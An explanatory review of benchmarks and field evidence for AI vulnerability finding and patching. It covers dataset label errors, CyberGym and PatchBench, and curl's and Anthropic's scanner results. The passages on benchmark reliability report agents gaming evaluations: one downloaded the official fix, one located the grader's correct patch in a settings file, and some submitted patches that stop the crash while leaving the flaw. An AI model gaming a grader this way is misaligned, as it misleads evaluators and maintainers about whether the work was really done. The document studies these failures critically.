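*Data and Context Matter* reports a much smaller drop for two small language models trained on a cleaner, more balanced dataset. CodeBERT had an F1 score of 91% on Big-Vul and 87% on PrimeVul, while a version of UniXcoder scored 94.7% and 89.1%. On PrimeVul's ordinary test set, an F1 of 87% with equal precision and recall would require a false positive rate of about 0.4%. When Ding and colleagues held their retrained models to a false positive rate of 0.5%, the models missed around 90% of the flaws. Better training data might explain some of that difference. A test set with a larger share of vulnerable functions would also raise F1. So would any overlap between the training and test data, which is possible because PrimeVul contains functions from Big-Vul.

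### A balanced test for every training set

One way to keep the proportion of vulnerable functions from skewing a comparison is to use the same balanced test for every detector. Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) built such a test, BenchVul, in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*. (Yikun Li also led the work on CleanVul.) BenchVul has 50 vulnerable functions and their 50 repaired versions for each of the 25 weaknesses on MITRE's 2024 list. The researchers trained UniXcoder on several datasets after removing any functions that also appeared in BenchVul. They then compared its accuracy on each dataset's own test with its accuracy on BenchVul. Both kinds of test were balanced, so guessing would score 50% on either.

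| UniXcoder trained on | Correct vulnerable labels in earlier audits | Accuracy on its own test | Accuracy on BenchVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 25% | 77.6% | 51.9% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 36% | 59.5% | 52.3% |
| CVEfixes | 51.7% | 71.3% | 60.7% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 58.8% | 61.9% |
| PrimeVul | 86% | 54.9% | 64% |
| CleanVul | 90.6% | 66.5% | 69.5% |
| TitanVul | – | 58.4% | 76.7% |

The version trained on Big-Vul fell almost to the level of guessing on BenchVul, and this time the base rate can't be the reason. Differences in programming language explain little of the drop either, because this version reached only 55.2% on BenchVul's C and C++ examples. Its F1 on the full test was 65%, slightly below the 67% F1 from flagging every function.

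Accuracy on BenchVul rises steadily with the share of correct labels in the training data. This is the best evidence so far that wrong labels cause much of the loss in accuracy, though it comes from only six datasets, which also differ in size, language and types of weakness. More data didn't make up for poor labels. UniXcoder reached 64.7% when trained on all the public datasets combined, compared with 76.7% when trained on TitanVul, a selection of 38,863 vulnerable functions and their fixes that language models had checked.

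Four of the seven versions did better on BenchVul than on their own test, so testing on a new dataset doesn't always lower the score. BenchVul may be easier because Li and colleagues kept only flaws that a reader can recognise from the function alone. It may also favour detectors trained on CleanVul or TitanVul, because language models filtered the examples in all three datasets in similar ways.

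Some of BenchVul's examples are artificial. When there were too few real ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a vulnerable function and a repaired version, GPT-4o checked them, and a person reviewed the result. Adding examples made the same way to TitanVul raised UniXcoder's accuracy on BenchVul from 76.7% to 87.4%. Its accuracy on hard-coded passwords rose from 60% to 83%. The researchers had only 21 real examples of that weakness, so at least 29 of BenchVul's 50 vulnerable functions with it must be artificial. UniXcoder may therefore have learned how Claude writes and repairs such code. The process also adds a comment describing each repair, which would show which function was repaired unless someone removed it.

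### Recent flaws in Linux and Chromium

Lu and Lagaisse built a test, VentiVul, from 100 Linux and 100 Chromium CVEs disclosed from May 2025 onwards. They checked each fix by hand and extracted 263 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, then added the other functions from the same files, for a total of 13,326. About 2% are vulnerable, compared with 37% to 46% in three of the training sets. This is far closer to the share in ordinary software, although every file in VentiVul is known to have had a flaw.

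The table shows results for the two detectors tested, LineVul and ReVeal, and for the most successful of four language models. A CVE counts as detected if the system flags at least one of its vulnerable functions.

| System | F1 | CVEs detected | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul trained on Juliet | 4.4% | 82% | 1.5% |
| LineVul trained on Devign | 3.9% | 100% | 0% |
| LineVul trained on Big-Vul | 6.9% | 38% | 2.3% |
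| LineVul trained on ICVul | 4.3% | 73% | 5.3% |
| ReVeal trained on Big-Vul | 8.7% | 27% | 5.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B, shown examples | 5.4% | 46% | 5.8% |
| Flagging every function | 3.9% | 100% | 0% |

LineVul trained on Devign detected every CVE because it flagged nearly every function. ReVeal trained on Big-Vul had the highest F1 of the trained detectors. It flagged 24% of the vulnerable functions and about 8% of the others, so it could partly tell them apart, but 19 in 20 of its alarms were false. ReVeal's scores exclude the functions it couldn't process.

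The two detectors trained on Big-Vul had transferred worst to the other datasets, but they had the highest F1 here. Familiar code may have helped, since Chromium and Linux are the two largest sources of the vulnerable functions that Real-Vul took from Big-Vul. But familiarity can't be the full explanation, because LineVul trained on Big-Vul detected 76% of the Chromium CVEs and none of the Linux ones.

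The four language models were small, and all came out before May 2025. The largest, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Two of the others, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, use only about 2.4 billion and 3 billion parameters at a time. Lu and Lagaisse limited every answer to 384 tokens, asked for only a label in a fixed format, and switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. The models therefore had no space to write out their steps, even when the prompt told them to consider the code step by step.

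Unusable answers lowered some of the scores further. With the step-by-step prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder had an F1 of 3.0% when the researchers counted such answers as errors and 8.2% when they left them out. No model got more than 6% of the pairs right in any setup. Larger reasoning models have done considerably better on other pairs, so these results are weak evidence of how the leading models of late 2026 would do on VentiVul.

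The models are unlikely to have trained on the answers, given VentiVul's dates, but a fix can become public before its CVE does, and Lu and Lagaisse acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Some code labeled harmless may also contain unreported flaws, though this is less likely in the pairs, because the researchers checked both versions against the fix.

### Models that nobody trained for the task

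General-purpose language models don't train on a particular benchmark's training set, but their scores can differ just as much between datasets. *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on Juliet and CVEfixes after removing comments and telltale function names. GPT-4o's accuracy was 90.7% on Juliet and 53.3% on CVEfixes.

The researchers attribute the gap mainly to real code being more complicated. Incorrect labels probably contributed too. If 29% of the examples are labelled vulnerable, as in the full CVEfixes data, and only about half of those labels are right, a perfect detector would have a measured accuracy of roughly 86%. Label errors could therefore account for up to 14 of the 37 points. GPT-4o may also have memorised parts of Juliet.

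Instructions written for one kind of code can make a model worse on another. Cázares (2026), in *Routing Ceilings Are Domain-Independent*, gave three open-weight models a "cheatsheet" listing the signs of a particular flaw. With the cheatsheet, GPT-OSS-120B scored a perfect F1 on synthetic code with hard-coded passwords, but scored 48.9% on real Python code with SQL injection flaws.

That 51-point gap comes partly from comparing two different flaws. Cázares had no synthetic examples of SQL injection, so used the result for hard-coded passwords instead. A hard-coded password is visible on one line, but recognising SQL injection requires working out where the text in a query comes from.

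Comparing scores on the real code alone is fairer. GPT-OSS-120B scored 61.5% on the SQL injection examples without the cheatsheet, and adding it lowered the score by about 13 points. F1 fell for all three models on both kinds of flaw. Each test had at most 30 examples, too few to measure the size of the effect, and the six results aren't independent because the models shared the same examples.

Some of the false alarms were for queries built from a table name that the developers had hard-coded, which an attacker can't change. Cázares then used the models' mistakes on the real code to rewrite the cheatsheet to exclude such cases, but GPT-OSS-120B's F1 on SQL injection fell again, to 41.7%.

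## Benchmarks that run whole programs

Some benchmarks replace the label with a test that anyone can rerun. If an input crashes a program before a fix but not after it, the flaw was real and the fix stopped at least that crash. The agent also gets the whole project, so it can read the callers and global variables that a function-level benchmark leaves out.

### From a fuzzer's crash to a test case

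The largest of these benchmarks take their cases from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the service has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects since 2016. OSS-Fuzz builds each project with sanitizers, checks that stop the program and print a detailed report when it misuses memory.

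Suppose OSS-Fuzz finds Larkspur's overflow by feeding the library altered images. Four steps turn the crash into a benchmark task:

1. OSS-Fuzz saves the image that caused the crash, reports it to the volunteers, and keeps testing new versions until the image no longer crashes the library.
2. A search through the last day's commits finds the first one that stops the crash. The version just before it is the vulnerable one.
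3. ARVO, a collection of flaws from OSS-Fuzz, packages the program with everything it needs to run, so that other researchers can reproduce the crash years later.
4. A benchmark adds a task and a scoring rule, which ARVO doesn't have.

CyberGym has 1,507 such tasks from 188 projects, mostly in C and C++. Wang and colleagues took 1,368 of them from ARVO and built the other 139, which are newer, directly from OSS-Fuzz. The benchmark has four levels. In Level 1, the main task, the agent gets the vulnerable version and a short description that GPT-4.1 wrote from the fix's commit message. It must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one, and it can run each attempt and revise it.

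| Level | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | The vulnerable version only |
| 1 | Also a description of the flaw |
| 2 | Also a trace of where the program crashed |
| 3 | Also the fix and the repaired version |

This design avoids the labelling errors of mined datasets, because nobody has to decide which of the functions changed by a fix was vulnerable.

The answer key can still be wrong when a fix is incomplete. An input that correctly triggers the flaw may crash the program both before and after the fix, and the benchmark then counts it as a failure. Agents working on CyberGym produced inputs that exposed 17 incomplete historical fixes.

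### Adding the search and the repair

At Level 1, the agent receives a description of a flaw that someone has already found. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), which has 920 flaws from 139 projects, removes that help. The agent must find a vulnerability in the project, produce an input that triggers it, and write a patch that stops the crash without breaking tests written by the project's own developers. A separate patch-only task starts with the triggering input and the crash report.

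The median project the agent must search has 1,811 files and about 613,000 lines, while the median fix changes seven lines in one file. Shi and colleagues found that agents often succeeded at patching flaws but had much more trouble finding and triggering them. Even a test that includes the search is therefore most informative about a security team's work when it reports results for finding, triggering and patching separately.

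Three smaller benchmarks cover other combinations of tasks. According to *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), SEC-bench began with 200 tasks and now has 300, drawn from OSS-Fuzz and CVE records. CVE-Bench covers critical flaws in web applications. BountyBench (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses flaws for which companies paid bounties of $10 to $30,485, so its results can also be stated in dollars.

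| Benchmark | Cases | Kind of code | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 | Mostly C and C++ | Triggers a described flaw |
| CyberGym-E2E | 920 | Projects in OSS-Fuzz | Finds, triggers and patches a flaw |
| SEC-bench | 300 | C and C++ | Triggers or patches a flaw, as separate tasks |
| CVE-Bench | 40 | Web applications | Exploits a flaw, with or without a description |
| BountyBench | 40 | 25 systems with bounty programmes | Detects, exploits or patches a flaw |

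BountyBench covers nine of the OWASP Top 10 risks, so it is much closer to the mix of findings in web security than the benchmarks based on OSS-Fuzz. But its builders had to set up each system by hand and write code to check every exploit and patch, which is why it has only 40 cases. A single case therefore changes a score by 2.5 percentage points. In 2025, OpenAI's Codex CLI patched 90% of the flaws but exploited 32.5%, while Claude Code patched 87.5% and exploited 57.5%.

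### Whether the scores still separate models

When CyberGym came out in 2025, the best agents solved about 20% of its tasks. Scores have since risen so much that Level 1 no longer separates the leading models.

| System | When | CyberGym Level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | by April 2026 | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 83.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | August 2026 | 83.8% |
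| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | 84.5% |
| TrendAI's system | August 2026 | about 97% |

The Opus figure comes from *CyberGym*, a page summarising Anthropic's own results. The August figures come from TrendAI, a security vendor describing its own lead on the scoreboard. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Mythos 5 by about 11 tasks out of 1,507, which could easily be chance.

TrendAI credits its score to the system around the model, and 30% of its proofs used no language model. That fits the origin of the cases, since a fuzzer had already triggered every flaw without a language model. A company's CyberGym score may therefore be a poor measure of the model inside its product.

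depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, from another vendor, argues that the test has reached its limit. Several companies now claim over 90%, and some of the remaining failures come from mismatched crash reports or from descriptions that don't agree with the fix. A difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark. depthfirst has its own unpublished benchmark to promote, but its recommendation to move to harder tests agrees with what the laboratories have done.

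Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists four tests of cyber capability, and CyberGym isn't among them. Two of the four, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, concern exploits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, so that benchmark is already becoming less useful for comparing the strongest models. A newsletter by Doroshenko reports that GPT-5.5 had reached 93.1% on CVE-Bench by June.

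Such ceilings have already misled people. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview looked alike on several benchmarks because both scored close to the maximum. Mythos was in fact much better at developing exploits.

BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, updated on November 25, 2026, reports results on a harder set of 100 private web and API tests in which agents get no source code and no hints. Claude Opus 5 solved 22, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21 each, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 12. These scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but the top three are too close to rank. The tests measure a different skill from reading code, and because their builders created the flaws, the results have some of the same problems as tests with planted bugs.

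Exploit benchmarks show how dangerous a model could be to an unpatched system, which helps laboratories decide who should get access to the model. They are less useful to a maintainer who needs to know whether a new finding is real.

### What a crash test leaves out

OSS-Fuzz can supply only flaws that a fuzzer reached and a sanitizer detected, so neither version of CyberGym can include a missing permission check that causes no crash. Wang and colleagues defend the focus on memory errors by citing reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, where such errors make up over 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities. That gives a browser maker good reason to care about the score, but it matters less to a company that writes web applications in Python.

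The crash may also start from an entry point that no attacker can reach. Fuzzers usually work through a fuzz target, a small program that passes input straight to one part of a library. A fuzz target for Larkspur might call the row-copying function directly with a width that the library's public functions would always reject. The crash would be real, but the maintainers might reasonably close the report as an ordinary bug. *AgenticRepair* (2026) used SEC-bench instead of CyberGym because an attacker may not be able to trigger crashes found through fuzz targets.

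CyberGym also leaves out a flaw if the commit message on its fix doesn't explain the problem, because GPT-4.1 would have nothing to turn into a description. CyberGym-E2E applies a similar rule in its first step, which removed about half the candidates. Both benchmarks therefore tend to exclude silent fixes, as mined datasets do, even though detecting a crash doesn't require a commit message.

At Level 1, the description can include the flaw's type, cause and approximate location. A team has similar information when it checks whether a published CVE affects its own software. According to earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite, a human expert takes about five hours to reproduce such a flaw. A team scanning Larkspur for unknown flaws has no such description. Level 0 and CyberGym-E2E are more like that task, although every project in them is known to contain at least one flaw that causes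 a crash.

CyberGym's success rate also doesn't measure false alarms. An agent can make 30 failed attempts before one works and still get full credit. An agent that sends maintainers only inputs that crash the program would spare them most false findings, which is a big advantage over a static analyser. But many flaws are hard to demonstrate this way, and agents that also report flaws they can't trigger may produce any number of wrong reports without lowering their score. depthfirst recommends measuring false positives per confirmed issue, which would count these wrong reports.

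### Remembered fixes and leaked answers

All of CyberGym's flaws were public by April 2025. Wang and colleagues used the 139 newer cases to look for contamination and found no strong effect on the models of 2025. The same comparison would reveal little about the newest models, such as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic gives their knowledge cutoff as June 2026, more than a year after the most recent case.

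Researchers can also look for memorisation by comparing an agent's patch with the one the developers wrote. Shen and colleagues did this for SEC-bench's 300 tasks. Their similarity measure ignores comments and the wording of messages, and compares the code around each change as well as the change itself. They treated any patch that scored above a set threshold as probably memorised.

| Model | Near-copies when shown only the relevant code | Near-copies when working as an agent |
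|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% |

Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra context in a full project helps models recall the fix. Another possible reason for the increase is that an agent with the crash report and a way to test its patch should find the right repair more often. There are few ways to write a missing bounds check, so some of these near-copies are probably independent work.

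The measure can also miss memorisation. Endor Labs, a security vendor, reports signs that GPT-6 Astra recalled known fixes. The company now grades the sequence of edits as well as the final patch, because an agent can start from a remembered fix and change it until it no longer resembles the original.

The largest reported drop was on exploits. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, says the model's score fell from 100% to 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Memorisation could explain much of the drop, but so could harder tasks.

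Agents can also find the answer during the test. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes three cases. One agent with web access downloaded the official fix within its first four actions. Another searched the project's history for an earlier, related repair and copied it almost line for line, as a human developer might have done. The third found the location of the grader's correct patch in a settings file. Removing the history and blocking web access prevent the first two, but a benchmark's score doesn't show whether its operators took either step.

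Faults in the setup can lower scores too. In one run, a hidden safety check inside Claude Code added about two minutes to every command, so agents ran out of time on large projects. In another case, an agent wrote a correct patch and a test. The agent's test prevented the developers' test from being added to the same file, so the grader recorded a failure.

### Patches that stop the crash

A benchmark can grade a patch by rerunning the input that caused the crash. In Larkspur, an agent could pass by rejecting any image exactly as wide as the one that caused the crash. Real agents rarely do anything so blatant, but many of their patches stop the crash without fixing its cause.

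Shen and colleagues give an example from the programming language mruby. Its compiler used the wrong number when deciding how to pass a function's arguments, and the program crashed much later, in code that reads them. The developers corrected the number. An agent instead added a check where the program crashed. That stopped the reported crash, but other code that reads arguments could still fail in the same way, and some calls could silently give wrong results.

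Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks on SEC-bench. In 92 tasks, the developers had made their repair outside the functions listed in the crash report, but 64% of the agent's patches for those tasks still changed one of the listed functions.

PatchBench, the benchmark that Shen and colleagues built in response, has 213 tasks in which the right repair lies outside those functions. They moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code so a remembered fix would no longer fit. A patch must also stop related crashes that fuzzers found by starting from the original crash, and the patched program must behave the same on harmless inputs as it does with a reference repair.

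| System | Stops the original crash | Stops related crashes too | Passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, from the AI Cyber Challenge | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |

Across the 11 systems, checking only the original crash overstated the success rate by a factor of 1.83. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any system. Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws whose cause is far from the crash, so these figures don't describe patching in general. An agent would probably do better on Larkspur, where the missing check belongs right next to the copy that fails.

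Le and colleagues collected 112 bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust, without selecting for distance, and graded patches with the tests that developers had added alongside the real fix. Such tests can catch a patch that stops a crash but breaks intended behavior. In PHP, for example, a function that produces a range of values crashed on certain mixtures of types. A patch that rejects all such mixtures would stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests. But PHP is supposed to accept some of them, such as a number and a numeral in quotation marks, and only the new test checks for that.

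| Model | Stops the crash | Passes the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |

About a third of the Opus patches that stopped the crash failed the developers' tests. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, describes the danger as a patch that blocks the path to the crash but leaves the flaw in place. Patches can also fail the tests for other reasons. The overcautious PHP patch closes the hole but sacrifices a feature, and a developer's test may require a design choice that another competent programmer would have made differently. The share of patches that leave a real vulnerability must therefore be lower than a third, though we can't tell from Le and colleagues' tests how much lower.

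Their figures show that, from the oldest model to the newest, results on the developers' tests rose by 17 points and results on the crash test rose by 12.5. This contradicts their statement that results on the developers' tests improved much more slowly. Scores on the crash test are nearing the maximum, so it has less room to show further progress than the stricter developers' tests.

The prompt affects whether a patch stops the crash more than whether it passes the developers' tests, which is harder. Telling Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test the C and C++ projects raised the share of crashes it stopped from 72% to 92%, but raised its score on the developers' tests only from 28% to 36%, or two more bugs out of 25. Two benchmarks that grade patches only by whether they stop the crash may therefore differ by 20 points because of a few lines of instructions.

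### The dispute over 1Password's study

In August 2026 Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, researchers at the password-manager company 1Password, published a much lower figure in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious, recently disclosed flaws in software such as Chrome, the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. They chose only flaws whose official fix spanned several files, functions or code paths. They also varied the instructions, including how accurate and complete the information in them was.

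noze's *Model-generated patches* gives the results for 6,080 patches:

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Removed the flaw and left other behaviour unchanged | 26.0% |
| Removed the flaw but changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Failed to remove the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Each of the two models graded its own patches and the other's, and the researchers averaged the grades. People reviewed cases where the models disagreed. This process would miss an error that both models made.

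The security company Trail of Bits published a critical review in September. According to Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, the review found that some prompts told agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test their work, and that the models ran at their default reasoning settings instead of the highest. After excluding cases where the agent seemed to have used the official fix, Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the task.

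The 86% and the 26.0% can both be accurate, because blocking one exploit is much easier than removing the flaw without side effects. Trail of Bits calls its own figure far too generous as a measure of repair. The other two studies show the same kind of gap, with the best systems stopping over 90% of crashes but passing the stricter checks about 60% of the time. 1Password's gap is wider, probably because of the difficult flaws and the misleading prompts.

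Whether the objection about prompts holds depends on what the study was for. 1Password replies in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* that the first phase was meant to model plausible constraints on developers, including wrong information about the cause. Developers do sometimes pass on a mistaken diagnosis, so the effect is worth measuring. But a result averaged over good and bad instructions depends on the mix the researchers chose, and nobody knows the right mix. 1Password accepts that its constraints may have held the tools back.

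A more serious limit is that the study covers only six flaws. Its 6,080 patches give precise results for those six but little basis for predicting results on a seventh. Wheeler points out that news reports often omitted that all six flaws were complex. In CyberGym-E2E, by contrast, the median repair is seven lines long.

The study also lacks a human baseline, so it's unclear whether 26.0% is poor for flaws this hard. flyingpenguin, a blog that strongly attacks the study, notes that the paper discusses first repairs by human maintainers of two projects and that both were defective. Two cases can't establish a rate. In one of them, the maintainers had shipped their own repair instead of a patch from Trail of Bits, so the reviewer had a stake in the argument too.

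Mierczuk and colleagues' most practical claim is that checking a patch for a complex flaw often takes as much understanding as writing one, so reviewers may spend most of their time rejecting bad patches. The claim doesn't depend on the exact percentage, but the study didn't time any reviewers. 1Password has since released all 6,480 patches it generated, so someone else could time reviewers on them.

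## What AI scanners report from live projects

Nobody has a list of a live project's flaws to check an AI system's reports against, so the nearest substitute is the maintainers' judgment of each report. The fullest public record of these judgments comes from curl, a data-transfer program and library that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes the outcomes of the reports his team receives.

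### curl before and after March 2026

Many of the first AI-written reports to curl were worthless. One, examined in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), blamed a function that didn't exist, described a crash that never happened, and included a made-up debugger session. By the time the project closed its bug bounty on February 1, 2026, fewer than one report in twenty was useful, according to a summary of Stenberg's talk *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*. Stenberg (2025) explains in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that assessing a report takes from hours to several days and usually involves several of the seven people on the security team.

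AI tools were also finding real flaws in curl during those months. In August 2025 Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown vulnerabilities, reported the flaw that became CVE-2025-9086. A month later an outside researcher sent over 200 suspected problems, most of them found with an AI analyser called ZeroPath, and the maintainers merged about 50 fixes. By May 2026 scans with ZeroPath, OpenAI's Codex Security and a tool from the company AISLE had led to between 200 and 300 fixes and perhaps a dozen CVEs. That is roughly 20 fixes per CVE, so most of what these tools found was worth fixing but no use to an attacker.

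From March 2026, reports from outsiders arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Nearly all of these reports showed signs of AI help, and 15% to 16% were confirmed as vulnerabilities, a share equal to or slightly higher than before AI.

Better models probably account for most of the improvement in reports. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) links the improvement to models' rapid progress on the CyberGym benchmark. curl had also stopped paying for reports only a month before the change, which may have driven away people who sent junk in the hope of money. But when Stenberg asked on social media, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same trend, and those projects are unlikely to have all closed a bounty at the same time.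 Stenberg calls the poll unscientific, and people with a flood of reports had more reason to answer.

Better reports haven't reduced maintainers' work. They can quickly dismiss a report that describes an invented function, but they have to understand a correct description of an obscure bug before they can say whether it matters. In late October curl was receiving about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Even at two hours each, that would be about 20 hours of work a day.

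The curl project responded by making all reports of low or medium severity public from October 26, so that anyone could help assess them. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of submissions in recent years had quickly turned out to be less than high severity.

### One scan, 45 reports

A few days later, curl joined a free scanning programme described in Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*. Anthropic usually has people review findings before sending them to maintainers. Projects that join OSS Scanner agree to skip that review and get the findings sooner.

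On November 5 the maintainers received 45 reports of vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity, plus 23 findings labelled as ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts on the 45:

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report recommended that the maintainers replace correct code with a version that would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

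The scanner's precision on this batch is 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if any real defect counts. Of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026, about 43% described ordinary bugs and about 15% described vulnerabilities, so roughly six in ten pointed to a real defect. Anthropic's scanner was therefore much better than the average reporter at finding defects, and somewhat worse at recognising which ones were security problems. Stenberg largely agrees, but adds that curl had recently raised its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities, which would lower the 11%.

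VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published while the review was under way, counted six confirmed vulnerabilities among the first 34 reports. The final total for all 45 was five, so some verdicts were evidently close. Most benchmarks have no category for such cases. A vulnerability dataset would have to label each of the 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerable or harmless, and a tool that described a bug perfectly could still lose points.

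Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right. More often, a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open after 13 days. Users had never complained about most of these problems, and Stenberg says the project may leave the programme if the findings stay so trivial.

Even so, curl had a good reason to join. Anthropic had recently found a high-severity flaw in it, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*. Finding one such flaw may help users more than all 45 later reports together, and a confirmation rate doesn't reflect that difference.

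### Anthropic's count of its own findings

OSS Scanner grew out of Project Glasswing, a larger campaign that Anthropic started in April 2026. By May 22 the company had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, according to a message by Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Number |
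|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Sent to maintainers directly, possibly with false positives | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |
| CVEs and GitHub advisories | 733 |

The first number counts candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or hypotheses that Claude produced, before anyone had checked whether they were vulnerabilities. The outside firms have reviewed about one in six and judged 94.2% of those valid. That rate may not hold for the rest, particularly if reviewers started with the most promising candidates.

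The 94.2% also seems hard to reconcile with the 11% from curl. Part of the difference must come from the review that OSS Scanner leaves out. Part may come from different standards, since a security firm can confirm that a defect is real, while curl's maintainers also decide whether it counts as a vulnerability. If the firms' standard is closer to "a real defect", the comparable figure from curl is 91%.

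VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, is much more critical. It compares the 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger with the total of 37,966, and calls the result "a staggering failure." The comparison is unfair because most of the 37,966 never reached a maintainer. Maintainers have patched 629 of the 5,087 that did, or 12%. This is still a small share, though many of the reports are recent. The dashboard's count of 629 is probably higher than the ledger's because Anthropic waits weeks after a patch before publishing the details.

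The ledger also marks over 1,650 findings as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. VulnCheck asks how the share of valid findings could have risen from 90.8% to 94.2% over the same period. Duplicates don't contradict that rise, since a flaw that someone else reported first is still real. But maintainers gain little from hearing about it twice, so the share of valid findings overstates how many are useful. The withdrawn findings would be a stronger reason to doubt the rise if the outside firms had approved them.

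VulnCheck has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026 up to early November, and knows of two that attackers have exploited. In a broader count for the first half of the year, it attributed 1,061 vulnerabilities to discovery with AI help, of which attackers exploited 14, or 1.3%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* notes that this is roughly the rate for all vulnerabilities, so there is no sign that attackers favor or avoid the flaws AI finds. A low rate could also mean that the search succeeded, with users installing fixes before attackers learned of the flaws.

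### AISLE's list and the Berkeley census

AISLE, one of the companies whose tools scanned curl, keeps a public list of the CVEs it has found. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the list had 287 CVEs in 78 projects, 134 of them rated high or critical. The paper discloses that all its authors have worked for or with AISLE.

A CVE is better evidence than a candidate finding because the flaw has gone through disclosure and received a public identifier. But a list of CVEs covers only the last row of a table like Anthropic's, so it can't show how many reports the maintainers of those 78 projects rejected or how long they spent rejecting them.

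Villa, Kaviani and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, keep a wider count, the Agentic Vulnerability Coverage Map. This daily census of CVEs credited to AI agents from many vendors tracks which kinds of vulnerability the agents are finding more or less often. Simecek and colleagues direct readers to it to check how typical AISLE's discoveries are. The census does not depend on what one company chooses to publicise, but it still relies on someone naming the agent in the CVE record, and it has the same gaps as any other count of CVEs.

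### How often scanners agree

Two companies that sell security products have tested whether different AI tools find the same flaws. One of them, Echo, gave three models the same code from three widely used open-source projects, with the same instructions for finding flaws and the same validation process. The models were Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, which anyone can download.

The three models produced 446 findings. Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and problems that no attacker could reach, which left 121 distinct issues. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 100 of these were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three. Some of the removed findings were repeats of correct ones, so the reduction from 446 to 121 isn't a false positive rate.

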